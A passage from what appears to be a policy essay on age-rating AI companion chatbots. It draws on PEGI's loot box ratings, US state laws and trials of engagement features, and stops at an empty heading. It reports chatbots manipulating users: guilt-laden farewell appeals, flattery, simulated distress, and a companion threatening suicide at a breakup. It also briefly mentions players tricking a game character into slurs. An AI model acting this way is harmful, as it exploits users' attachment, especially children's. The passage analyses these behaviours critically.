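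The objection is that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Many things that children enjoy correlate with some problem, and a board that needs only a correlation could raise the age rating for most of them. Precaution also doesn't explain the choice of 16. The link looks strongest among older teenagers, and a 16 rating lets many of them in. A board might have chosen 18 if it was worried about gambling, or 12 if it was worried about children's understanding of odds.

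Parents may also take a 16 rating less seriously if they find it absurd that a football game with card packs now gets the same rating as games with serious violence. PEGI answers that a high rating is meant to inform parents, not to punish, and it told the briefing that 75% of parents wanted the final say regardless of any ban. But where the law makes the rating binding, as it does for boxed games in Britain, a 15-year-old can't buy the game in a shop whatever the parents think.

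Politics probably affected the timing. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) suggests that PEGI may have wanted to show that self-regulation works before the European Union passes its planned Digital Fairness Act. In October 2025, a European Parliament committee had called for that law to ban gambling-like mechanisms in games that minors can use.

On balance, precaution justifies a higher age rating for loot boxes more easily than it justifies a ban. A board can reverse a rating, and a publisher can avoid it and keep the game by selling items directly. Valve sold skins that way before it introduced random cases in 2013, according to Baldocchi. The case for setting the rating at 16 is weaker, because the evidence does not favour that age over nearby ones.

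### Balatro and the football games

PEGI did not yet factor paid random items into its age ratings, but it was strict about games that looked like gambling. From 2020, it rated games 18 if they simulated casino games or betting, even without real money, according to Osborne Clarke's *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe* (2026).

This policy worked against Balatro, a poker-themed game which PEGI first rated 18 for its gambling imagery even though it sold no random items. Football games sold random packs for real money but had no gambling imagery. Reed Smith notes that many sports titles with paid random items got low PEGI ratings because they lacked mature content.

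PEGI reversed course in February 2025 and reclassified the games Balatro and Luck Be A Landlord. It said it would write finer criteria for gambling themes, with fantastical mechanics rated closer to a 12 and realistic casino simulations rated 18. Reed Smith wrote in its 2026 client alert that it had found no sign of the new criteria, but by the June briefing PEGI was describing its gambling criteria as completely overhauled.

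There was some reason for Balatro's original 18 rating. A child who spends weeks making poker hands may later find a real poker table more familiar, and a ratings board could reasonably consider that. But PEGI could not tell from the imagery whether a child could lose money. If its raters had asked what the player pays, what decides the result and what the player can lose, they would have been more concerned about the football games than about Balatro.

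### What carries over to chatbots

It is easy to make the same mistake with chatbots. A plain homework helper may store a child's secrets and send messages at bedtime, while a companion with a cartoon girlfriend's face, which looks riskier, may do neither. A rater has to check what each product does before deciding which needs the higher age rating. Cause is also hard to establish with chatbots, since a lonely teenager who talks to one for hours may have been lonely before downloading it.

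Loot boxes, however, are much easier to observe than a chatbot's memory or affectionate manner. Each one is a purchase with a price and a date. A rater can find it in the game's shop, a parent can find it on a bank statement, and a researcher can compare a year's spending with a score for problem gambling. The chatbot's features can affect every reply, so there is no single event to count. Researchers can count minutes or messages, but they couldn't use those figures to tell an hour of algebra from an hour of confiding in a virtual boyfriend.

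Precaution may also take more away from chatbot users than from game players. A publisher can replace a loot box with an item at a fixed price, and the football game plays much as before. Removing a chatbot's memory stops it from bringing up last week's secrets to keep a child talking, but also from recalling which step of long division the child keeps getting wrong.

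## Deciding what counts as a feature

Before rating a chatbot, a rater needs a list of features to look for and a way to observe each one.

The word "affordance", from psychology, helps separate what a rater can check from what they can't. James Gibson used it in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) for what surroundings offer a particular animal. For example, a ledge at an adult's knee height offers a seat to the adult but not to a toddler. Donald Norman brought the word into design in 1988, and designers now use it mostly for what an object's appearance suggests people can do with it, such as pull a door by its handle.

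A feature is part of the product, whereas an affordance also depends on the user. Persistent memory, for example, is a feature, but whether it leads a child to confide in a chatbot depends partly on how lonely the child is. A rater can test for memory with an ordinary account, but would have to know the child to judge whether it would have that effect.

### Four kinds of feature

Candidate features fall into four kinds: parts of the app, capabilities of the system, framing, and conversational habits that the model acquired in training.

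Streaks, notifications, paid tiers and time limits are all parts of the app. A rater can open an account in a child's name, leave the phone alone for a few days and count the notifications. California's new child-safety law for chatbots, known as Adam's Law, regulates several of these parts. According to the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), companies must turn push notifications off by default for children and limit children's use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law passed in September 2026, and the duties begin in July 2027.

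System capabilities include memory, tools and voice. A rater can test memory by mentioning a dog's name, then starting a new conversation the next day and asking about pets. If the chatbot names the dog, it has memory. If it doesn't, the software may still have stored the name without using it, so the rater also needs the developer's account of what the product stores.

The rater also needs a precise definition of memory. Adam's Law defines "persistent conversational memory" as the use of earlier conversations in later ones, but excludes information needed for safety, identification, user preferences or device settings. It also excludes old chats that users aged 16 and over can reopen, as long as the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. Under this definition, a chatbot that brings up something a user confided last week clearly has memory. One that recalls which step of long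 division a child gets wrong probably does too, unless the developer can present the information as an educational setting.

Framing covers the persona, the name and face, the app store description and the advertisements. A rater can observe these directly, but lawmakers disagree about how much they should matter. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) removes the exemption for a customer-service or productivity bot if the company markets it to consumers as a companion. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would disregard marketing and labels altogether. The Illinois approach has some merit, since a company can quickly delete the word "girlfriend" from its store page without changing the product.

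Conversational habits include asking follow-up questions, flattering the user, declaring affection and discouraging the user from leaving. They don't appear in any settings menu, and often nobody at the company deliberately designed them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains that flattery arises when developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful, which can teach it to favour whatever supports the user's story. A rater can find these habits only by talking to the chatbot.

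A message like "I miss you, come back" is part of the app when it arrives as a notification, which a parent can switch off, but it is a habit of the chatbot when the chatbot writes it during a conversation. Under Adam's Law, notifications are off by default, and companies must separately take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently.

### The objection that habits are content

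Conversational habits exist only in generated text, so a critic can argue that rating them is the same as rating the product's output.

New York's latest chatbot law treats many kinds of output as features. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) was signed by the governor on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will prohibit twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Nine of the twelve consist of generating certain outputs, including flattery, personal opinions, unsolicited questions about the user's emotions, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. A tenth, deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature, also depends on outputs because of how the act defines deception. Another item on the list lets the attorney general add features by regulation.

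Only the remaining item describes what an engineer would ordinarily call a feature. It prohibits a chatbot from using health or personal information the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

The act applies to these features "at any point" during an interaction, so a single reply might violate it. If a pupil asks which of two essay titles is better and the chatbot answers "I prefer the second", it has arguably expressed a personal opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said the law raised questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

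The usual reply is that a rater should assess stable tendencies and defaults instead of single messages. A car's fuel consumption varies with the driver, but a standard test cycle still produces a figure that buyers can use to compare models. Similarly, a rater could send many chatbots the same messages and report how often each one flattered the user.

Researchers have already measured at least one tendency like this. The California committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than people's answers did. That figure describes the models' general behaviour, which no single reply could show. A rater could also use the human answers as a baseline for judging how much agreement is too much.

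The reply is most convincing for behaviors with a clear trigger. Connecticut's law lists eight manipulative techniques that companies must try to stop chatbots from using with minors. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account. A rater can say goodbye to a chatbot in a hundred conversations and count how often it responds this way. "Excessively praising" the user, which is also on the list, is harder to count because it has no clear trigger and no threshold for what is excessive.

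California's drafts show how hard flattery is to define. In the version the committee analysed in July, "sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The final law covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". This is better for raters, who can't tell a company's purpose from a transcript, but two raters could still disagree about whether it is disproportionate to call a ten-year-old's first poem wonderful.

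Rates are less useful for rare but serious replies, because even a low rate can mean regular exposure. If a chatbot encourages secrecy in one reply out of a thousand, a child who receives 50 replies a day will see such a reply every 20 days on average. These cases still need continuous output testing.

Users can turn a plain assistant into a companion by asking, and a rating based only on default behavior would miss this. An assistant might never declare affection in a standard test but agree to be a teenager's boyfriend as soon as she suggests it.

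A rater can make that request too and learn something lasting about the product from the response. The chatbot may refuse, play the boyfriend for one conversation, or still be playing him the next day. Persistent memory makes the last outcome more likely, since a single request can then affect every later conversation. For each habit, the rater could record whether it appears by default, only on request, or not at all, and whether it carries over to a new conversation. The rater would need to use the same wording with every chatbot.

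The critic is right that someone has to read a chatbot's output to rate its habits. But the result differs from a content rating. A chatbot can use clean language and still beg a child to stay in nine out of ten goodbyes, and a rater looking for sex and violence would have no reason to report that. The objection also does not apply to the other three kinds of feature.

Adam's Law suggests a practical division between settings and behavior. It requires memory and notifications to be off by default for children, which can be checked with a yes or no. For flattery, claims of emotion and simulated romance, it requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the output, which allows for occasional failures. A rating scheme could similarly record settings through a questionnaire and use tests to measure how often a product produces these outputs.

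### How the laws define a companion

Lawmakers have had to sort the same features to specify which products their rules cover. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, by the Reed Smith lawyers Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, counts twelve states that had enacted chatbot laws by July 2026. The states haven't agreed on a name or a definition for these products. Connecticut regulates an "artificial intelligence companion" and Idaho a "conversational AI service".

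| Law or bill | Status | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | In force | Designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue |
| California SB 243, 2025 | In force | Gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | Gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship |
| New York, 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | Gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language |
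| Federal GUARD bill | Through Senate committee in April 2026; not law by 20 August | Designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy (as introduced) |
| Federal CHAT bill | Proposed | Exists mainly to simulate interpersonal or emotional interaction |

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) comes closest to a list of features. It defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on matters personal to the user. Memory is a capability, asking about emotions is a pattern of behaviour, and the personal dialogue depends partly on what the user shares.

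The three elements are joined by "and", so a product that lacks any one of them is not an AI companion. An earlier bill in the New York State Assembly had a looser list that included "asking questions" and "providing advice", which would cover almost any homework helper. The final wording avoids that problem but makes the definition easier to evade.

California's test in SB 243 is closer to an affordance. It asks whether a chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and almost any fluent chatbot could do that for someone lonely enough. The definition adds human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions, but it introduces them with "including", which leaves some doubt about whether they are requirements or only examples. Adam's Law uses the same definition, so the same doubt applies to its new duties.

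Connecticut dropped the reference to social needs and made the ability to sustain a relationship a separate requirement. This is still broad, and seven exclusions do much of the narrowing:

- Business, productivity, customer-service and education bots that the company doesn't market as companions.
- Game characters that stay within the game's subject matter.
- Smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship or encourage attachment.
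- Narrow teaching tools tied to a curriculum.
- Health-care tools that have no human-like features and don't serve social needs.
- Tools for a single task or topic, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.
- Suppliers of AI models that don't alone decide how the final product uses them.

If a toymaker builds a talking bear on another company's model, the exclusion for suppliers means that the toymaker, not the model's supplier, would probably be responsible for the bear as a companion.

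New York's 2026 law makes little distinction between companions and other chatbots. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes ordinary assistants. The law exempts customer-service bots and research or efficiency tools only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. Its prohibitions also apply to anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, and a company may have to pay up to $25,000 for each violation.

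The two federal bills depend more on what the developer intended. The CHAT bill covers a chatbot whose "primary purpose" is to simulate interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski point out in *Leveling Up Regulation* that the bill doesn't define "interpersonal interaction", which could cover any AI that mainly converses in a natural way. On a narrower reading, the words "primary purpose" would exclude a general assistant even if thousands of teenagers used it for company.

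The harm done by a wrong classification depends on the rules that then apply. *AI companion and chatbot app age assurance regulations* (Chen, 2026) reports that the GUARD bill would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, with no exception for parental consent. A harmless tutor wrongly classed as a companion would lose all its users under 18. Under Adam's Law, the same mistake would mainly lead to default limits that a parent could lift, along with audits and paperwork for the company.

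China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication, and that also interact emotionally with users. The emotional requirement would exclude a search tool that merely sounds human. Australia's online safety codes name companion chatbots but mainly regulate what they generate, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* describes the frameworks in Australia, Britain, California and New York as generally regulating categories of generated content. That description fits Australia's codes but omits California's rules on memory and notifications.

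### Four products under two definitions

The 2025 definitions from New York and California classify some ordinary products differently. A rater could compare them by applying both to a companion app whose character remembers users and asks about their feelings, a general assistant with memory, an airline's customer-service bot, and the AI-powered Darth Vader that Epic Games added to Fortnite in 2025.

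| Product | New York, 2025 | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably exempt as a research or efficiency tool | Probably covered |
| Customer-service bot | Exempt | Exempt |
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Not covered, because he has no memory | Exempt if he keeps to the game |

The companion app is the easy case, but its developer could still avoid New York's definition by removing the app's memory or training the character to wait until the user mentions her feelings before asking about them. Either change would remove one of the definition's three elements, even if the character still called himself her boyfriend. California's definition would be harder to avoid, because he would still be capable of meeting her social needs.

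General assistants are the hardest products to classify. One 14-year-old may use an assistant for algebra, while another tells it every night about her parents' divorce. A definition of the product can't separate the two girls because they use the same product. New York probably exempts it for both, which leaves the second girl without protection, while California probably covers it for both, including the girl who only wants help with algebra.

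A memory test alone wouldn't separate companions from other chatbots. The Illinois bill would presume that any application is a companion if it remembers past conversations with a user and draws on them in later replies. That would cover the algebra tutor but not a romantic character that keeps no memory from one day to the next. A Virginia bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act*, sets an even lower threshold. Its definition of a "chatbot" requires keeping track of a conversation across exchanges, which almost every chatbot does.

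Both definitions sensibly leave out the airline's bot. But New York's exemption depends on what the business uses the system for. A shop could put a general model behind its help button and remain exempt, even if a customer spent the evening discussing a break-up with it. New York's 2026 law closes this gap by requiring that the bot be unable to discuss anything outside that purpose. Taken literally, that may be too strict, since a delivery company's bot might lose its exemption by answering one question about football.

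The game character Darth Vader talks to players aloud and comments on their outfits and Star Wars. Frei and colleagues note that he doesn't remember earlier interactions, so he doesn't meet the first element of New York's definition. New York has no exemption for games, and a different game character could easily meet all three elements. For example, a travelling companion in a long role-playing game might remember the player for months and ask how her day was.

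California exempts a game character that talks only about the game and "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. Irvin and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee these limits. Almost as soon as Vader appeared, players got him to swear and use slurs, and similar tricks might get him to discuss a forbidden subject. The lawyers also worry about serious games. A character in a game about grief would probably have to discuss mental health, and the game would then lose its exemption however carefully its writers handled the subject.

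The exemption may also be too generous to romance games. Frei and colleagues want an exemption like California's to spare Vader from heavy regulation, but not in-game AI boyfriends such as those in the Chinese game Love and Deepspace. But romance is the subject of such a game, so a boyfriend who talked only about the relationship in the story and never became sexually explicit might meet every condition of the exemption.

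A law has to classify each product as a companion or not because legal duties depend on the answer, but a rater can record memory, notifications, persona and declarations of affection separately without making that decision. The results for Darth Vader and the boyfriend would then look quite different, even though both are game characters.

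## Weighing companionship framing and engagement prompts

A chatbot may call itself a user's boyfriend or beg her to stay when she says goodnight. Whether either feature should affect the age rating depends largely on what it does to users. As with loot boxes, a link between heavy use and a problem does not show what causes the problem. Companionship framing might make people lonelier, long hours with any chatbot might do so, or lonely people might be more likely to download a companion chatbot.

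A higher age rating makes sense if the companionship framing causes the harm. If the harm comes from the hours people spend chatting, a daily time limit would help more. And if people use chatbots because they are lonely, a high age rating could take company away from those who need it most. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in a single feature.

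### How the two features work

Companionship framing usually starts with persona instructions, which tell the model to act as a friend, mentor or partner. In character, the model may joke, express feelings, mention experiences it can't have had, and gradually confide in the user, which encourages her to confide in return. Some apps also mark the relationship's progress. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes an app called Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. A relationship level that rises with use would similarly suggest that the user's time has built something.

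Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School explains the appeal of AI companions through attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe the bond between infants and their carers. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he argues that companions attract strong attachment because they are always available, seem to understand and rarely judge. They can also appear to need care, in which case a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in distress.

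Engagement prompts work at different moments. A closing question gives users something to answer at the end of every reply. A farewell appeal is a reply to "goodbye" meant to keep them talking. Unprompted messages reach them after they have left, and a streak gives them a reason to return before the day ends.

### Appeals at goodbye

The best experiments on engagement prompts concern farewell appeals. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three datasets included a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. Farewell appeals therefore reach the most engaged users most often, though they reach only a minority of conversations overall.

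The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, each after only four message exchanges. Five of the apps used emotional appeals in an average of 37.4% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied at random with either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals modelled on those in the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

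| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretended grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
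| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The increase in time ranged from about 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of how much people varied), which is a moderate to large effect. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, sounds more dramatic because the comparison group sent almost no messages. The most effective appeal added less than a minute and a half.

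Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at something more to say, while anger led some people to send extra messages in reply to the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated after the appeal that they wanted to leave. Many users were being polite, and one reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

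The hint worked without an existing relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, it was as effective after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. This is good evidence that the feature itself causes the effect, since participants were new to Jessie and were randomly assigned the reply they received.

The hint that the companion had one more thing to say was the most effective appeal and the only one that provoked no measurable backlash. A rating body that waited for complaints would probably not hear about this hint, though it would hear about a companion that pretended to grab someone's arm.

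However, the experiments measured a single goodbye, which the researchers told participants to send. They don't establish whether people who receive such appeals every night sleep less, see fewer friends or become more attached. De Freitas predicts that appeals will work better on users who are already attached, because they have more at stake when the companion seems distressed. Guilt explained none of the effect in the Jessie experiment, but 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot.

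The results do not automatically apply to other engagement prompts either. A notification arrives while the user is doing something else, and it is easier to ignore than a direct reply. A closing question may annoy some users but help others with their homework. A rater who wants to raise an age rating because of streaks needs separate evidence or a different reason, such as PEGI's view that younger children do not understand penalties for staying away.

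### Changing how friendly the model is

A pair of British trials comes closest to testing companionship framing as a single feature. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal calculations to shift its replies in a chosen direction. Unlike a written persona, a steering vector has an adjustable strength and is hard for users to override through conversation.

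The team made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether the topics were personal or political and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. In the second trial, another 1,506 adults each had only one conversation.

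At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the friendlier versions felt six points sadder when conversations ended and ten points better understood. They were also about six points more interested in having an AI companion in future, and their view of the chatbot moved 14 points from tool towards friend.

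The effect of friendliness on attachment peaked at a moderate setting and weakened at the strongest, which people seemed to find off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 other models and found that the typical one released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak. A general assistant may therefore have much of the warmth that fosters attachment even without a girlfriend persona, while an absurdly affectionate character may foster less attachment than one would expect.

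Four weeks of using the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to detect even a small average effect. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social ties, was also close to zero.

An average can hide harm to a minority. The researchers looked for people whose sadness at parting grew while their liking for the chatbot fell, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimated that the friendlier versions produced one more case for every 23 users than the colder ones did. For people who had both a friendly model and personal conversations, the estimate was one in 11. These figures deserve some caution because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and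 sadness about that loss is not necessarily dependency.

The trial's comparison may also overstate the effect of the feature in the products a rater sees. The researchers mostly compared friendly models with deliberately cold ones, whereas a company that removed a companion persona would probably replace it with an ordinary polite assistant. That smaller change would presumably have a smaller effect.

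Conversation topic sometimes mattered more than the model's manner. Personal conversations raised reliance on the chatbot by almost nine points compared with political ones, while friendliness raised it by less than three. People who discussed personal matters also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). Access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

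### Voice, time and choice

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab varied a chatbot's voice, a different way of making it seem human. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

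For the same amount of use, people who used either voice version of the chatbot ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. Dependence was lowest with the engaging voice, which sounded the most human. The differences were very small, and some of the advantages disappeared among people who talked for longer each day.

People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. The researchers adjusted their main results for time spent, so those results exclude any harm that a voice might do by keeping people talking. The trial therefore suggests that an engaging voice is no worse than text for the same amount of use, but it doesn't show whether an app that uses one is worse overall.

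People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. The researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Some people may have talked more because they were already lonely. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists the trial's preregistered questions, which concern voices and topics rather than hours of use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

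Few participants used ChatGPT heavily. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was about 28. A teenager who spends two hours every evening with a companion is far outside that range, and her risks may not rise in proportion to her use.

Later research suggests that ordinary chatbots can change where people look for support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose a person or an AI to talk to about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whatever their original choice. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial of 981 people, preferences moved from humans towards AI when the conversations were personal.

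*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) concludes that this shift happened "with no special emotional design", which is awkward for anyone rating companions. A high age rating for apps that call themselves companions would not affect a teenager who starts telling a homework assistant her troubles. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), nearly half of the users who did not give companionship as their main purpose had at least one companion-like conversation.

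### Evidence from existing users

Trials last weeks and involve people who may never have wanted a companion. Studies of existing users cover longer relationships and heavier use but make it harder to establish cause and effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and by the second survey they relied on Character.AI more for company. Continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, and the researchers found that spending less time with people in person accounted for most of the link.

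The associations were small, and almost two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey. The researchers measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey. Users might have seen less of their friends because of the chatbot, or talked to the chatbot more after losing touch with them. Use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later once the researchers accounted for later use.

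Reddit provides far more descriptions of companion use, but it is less clear whom they represent. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions. They grouped the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and inferred benefits, harms and signs of addiction from the text.

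Users of romantic companions more often described strong attachment and using the chatbot to manage their mood, but disruption to daily life appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). A rater who treated romance as the only risky kind of companionship would miss this. Coaches may not be causing the disruption, though, since people whose lives are already in trouble may be more likely to want one.

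The posts cannot show how common any of these problems are. People who write about their companions on Reddit are unusual, and the researchers took only posts with a certain number of votes from the Character.AI community. No clinician assessed the writers. The percentages describe what people posted about, so they should not appear on a label as the risk of addiction from an AI coach.

Chen and Hiniker studied only 16 people but in much more detail, interviewing each for about an hour. All were aged 18 to 25 during their relationships with AI partners, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to continue, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward without being asked. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

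These replies came from real products and went to real customers, whereas the Jessie experiment could only imitate such exchanges. The researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the cases they found may be unusually dramatic. Even without knowing how common suicide threats are, a rater can still think that a product sold to teenagers should never make one.

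Past experience also shapes how people react to a new chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. Fang and colleagues reported that participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial who had used companion apps before were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end. Some of a product's apparent effect therefore comes from its users' past experience.

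### What companions do for people

A rating that counted only the risks would misinform parents. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a comparison group. According to De Freitas, who worked on that research, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or using a task-based assistant. The main reason seemed to be that participants felt heard.

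Companionship framing may therefore do some good that a plain assistant would not. But the relief did not build up from one session to the next, and studies of lasting benefits have mixed results. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

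That comparison may slightly favor the human partners. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. He also describes a six-week trial he co-authored, in which a wellbeing companion app improved students' emotional health compared with students who did not receive it. That app's purpose was quite different from a virtual girlfriend's.

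Companion apps don't always become habits either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, Replika was less habit-forming than the word games.

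An average may miss the most important benefit for people with few alternatives. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty wrote, unprompted, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody can verify what would have happened without the app. But a teenager who can't talk to her family may lose more from a ban than one with a large circle of friends.

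None of these benefits seems to require a farewell appeal. A companion can be available to listen at midnight and still let the user leave when they say goodnight. De Freitas recommends keeping the availability and empathy while removing the guilt and simulated distress.

### Children and teenagers

All the trials of live conversations described so far recruited adults or university students. The main evidence on minors comes from surveys and from a study in which children read conversations instead of having them.

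The American survey that De Freitas summarises covered AI companion use among 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025. Almost three-quarters had tried a companion, and 13% used one daily. Eighteen percent had used one to practise social interactions, and 12% had used one to seek emotional or mental health support. A third had chosen an AI over a person for a serious conversation. The survey shows that teenagers use companions for much the same purposes as adults, but it does not show whether companions help or harm them.

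*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, two chatbot conversations about being ignored in a school project. The chatbot was warm in one, claiming to care and promising always to be there, and supportive but impersonal in the other, where it mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among children who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the warm version, 14% preferred the impersonal one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents also favoured the warm version, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%.

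Children felt emotionally closer to the warm chatbot than to the impersonal one (3.6 versus 2.8 out of 5), but did not find it significantly more helpful. Children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the impersonal one. Companionship framing may therefore appeal most to the children who have the most reason to rely on a chatbot.

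The study can't show that children would come to rely on the chatbot, because each child read only one short exchange. The two versions also differed in several ways, including their tone and the reminder about feelings. A company could probably make a chatbot that is both warm and honest about being a machine, but the study did not test that.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companions, cites research linking companion use with dependence, social withdrawal and distorted expectations of relationships. As with the adult surveys, it is unclear whether companion use causes these problems. De Freitas expects adolescents to be especially susceptible to a companion that seems to need them, because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their self-control. This is plausible but still a prediction. In the OpenAI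 and MIT trial, older adults were more likely than younger ones to become emotionally dependent, so a rater shouldn't assume that vulnerability falls with age.

An ethics committee that refused to let researchers assign children to a manipulative companion might still let a company switch off farewell appeals for a random half of its current teenage users and compare the two groups' sleep and time online. Companies could run such a trial cheaply, since they already control the feature and hold the usage records.

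### How much weight each feature can bear

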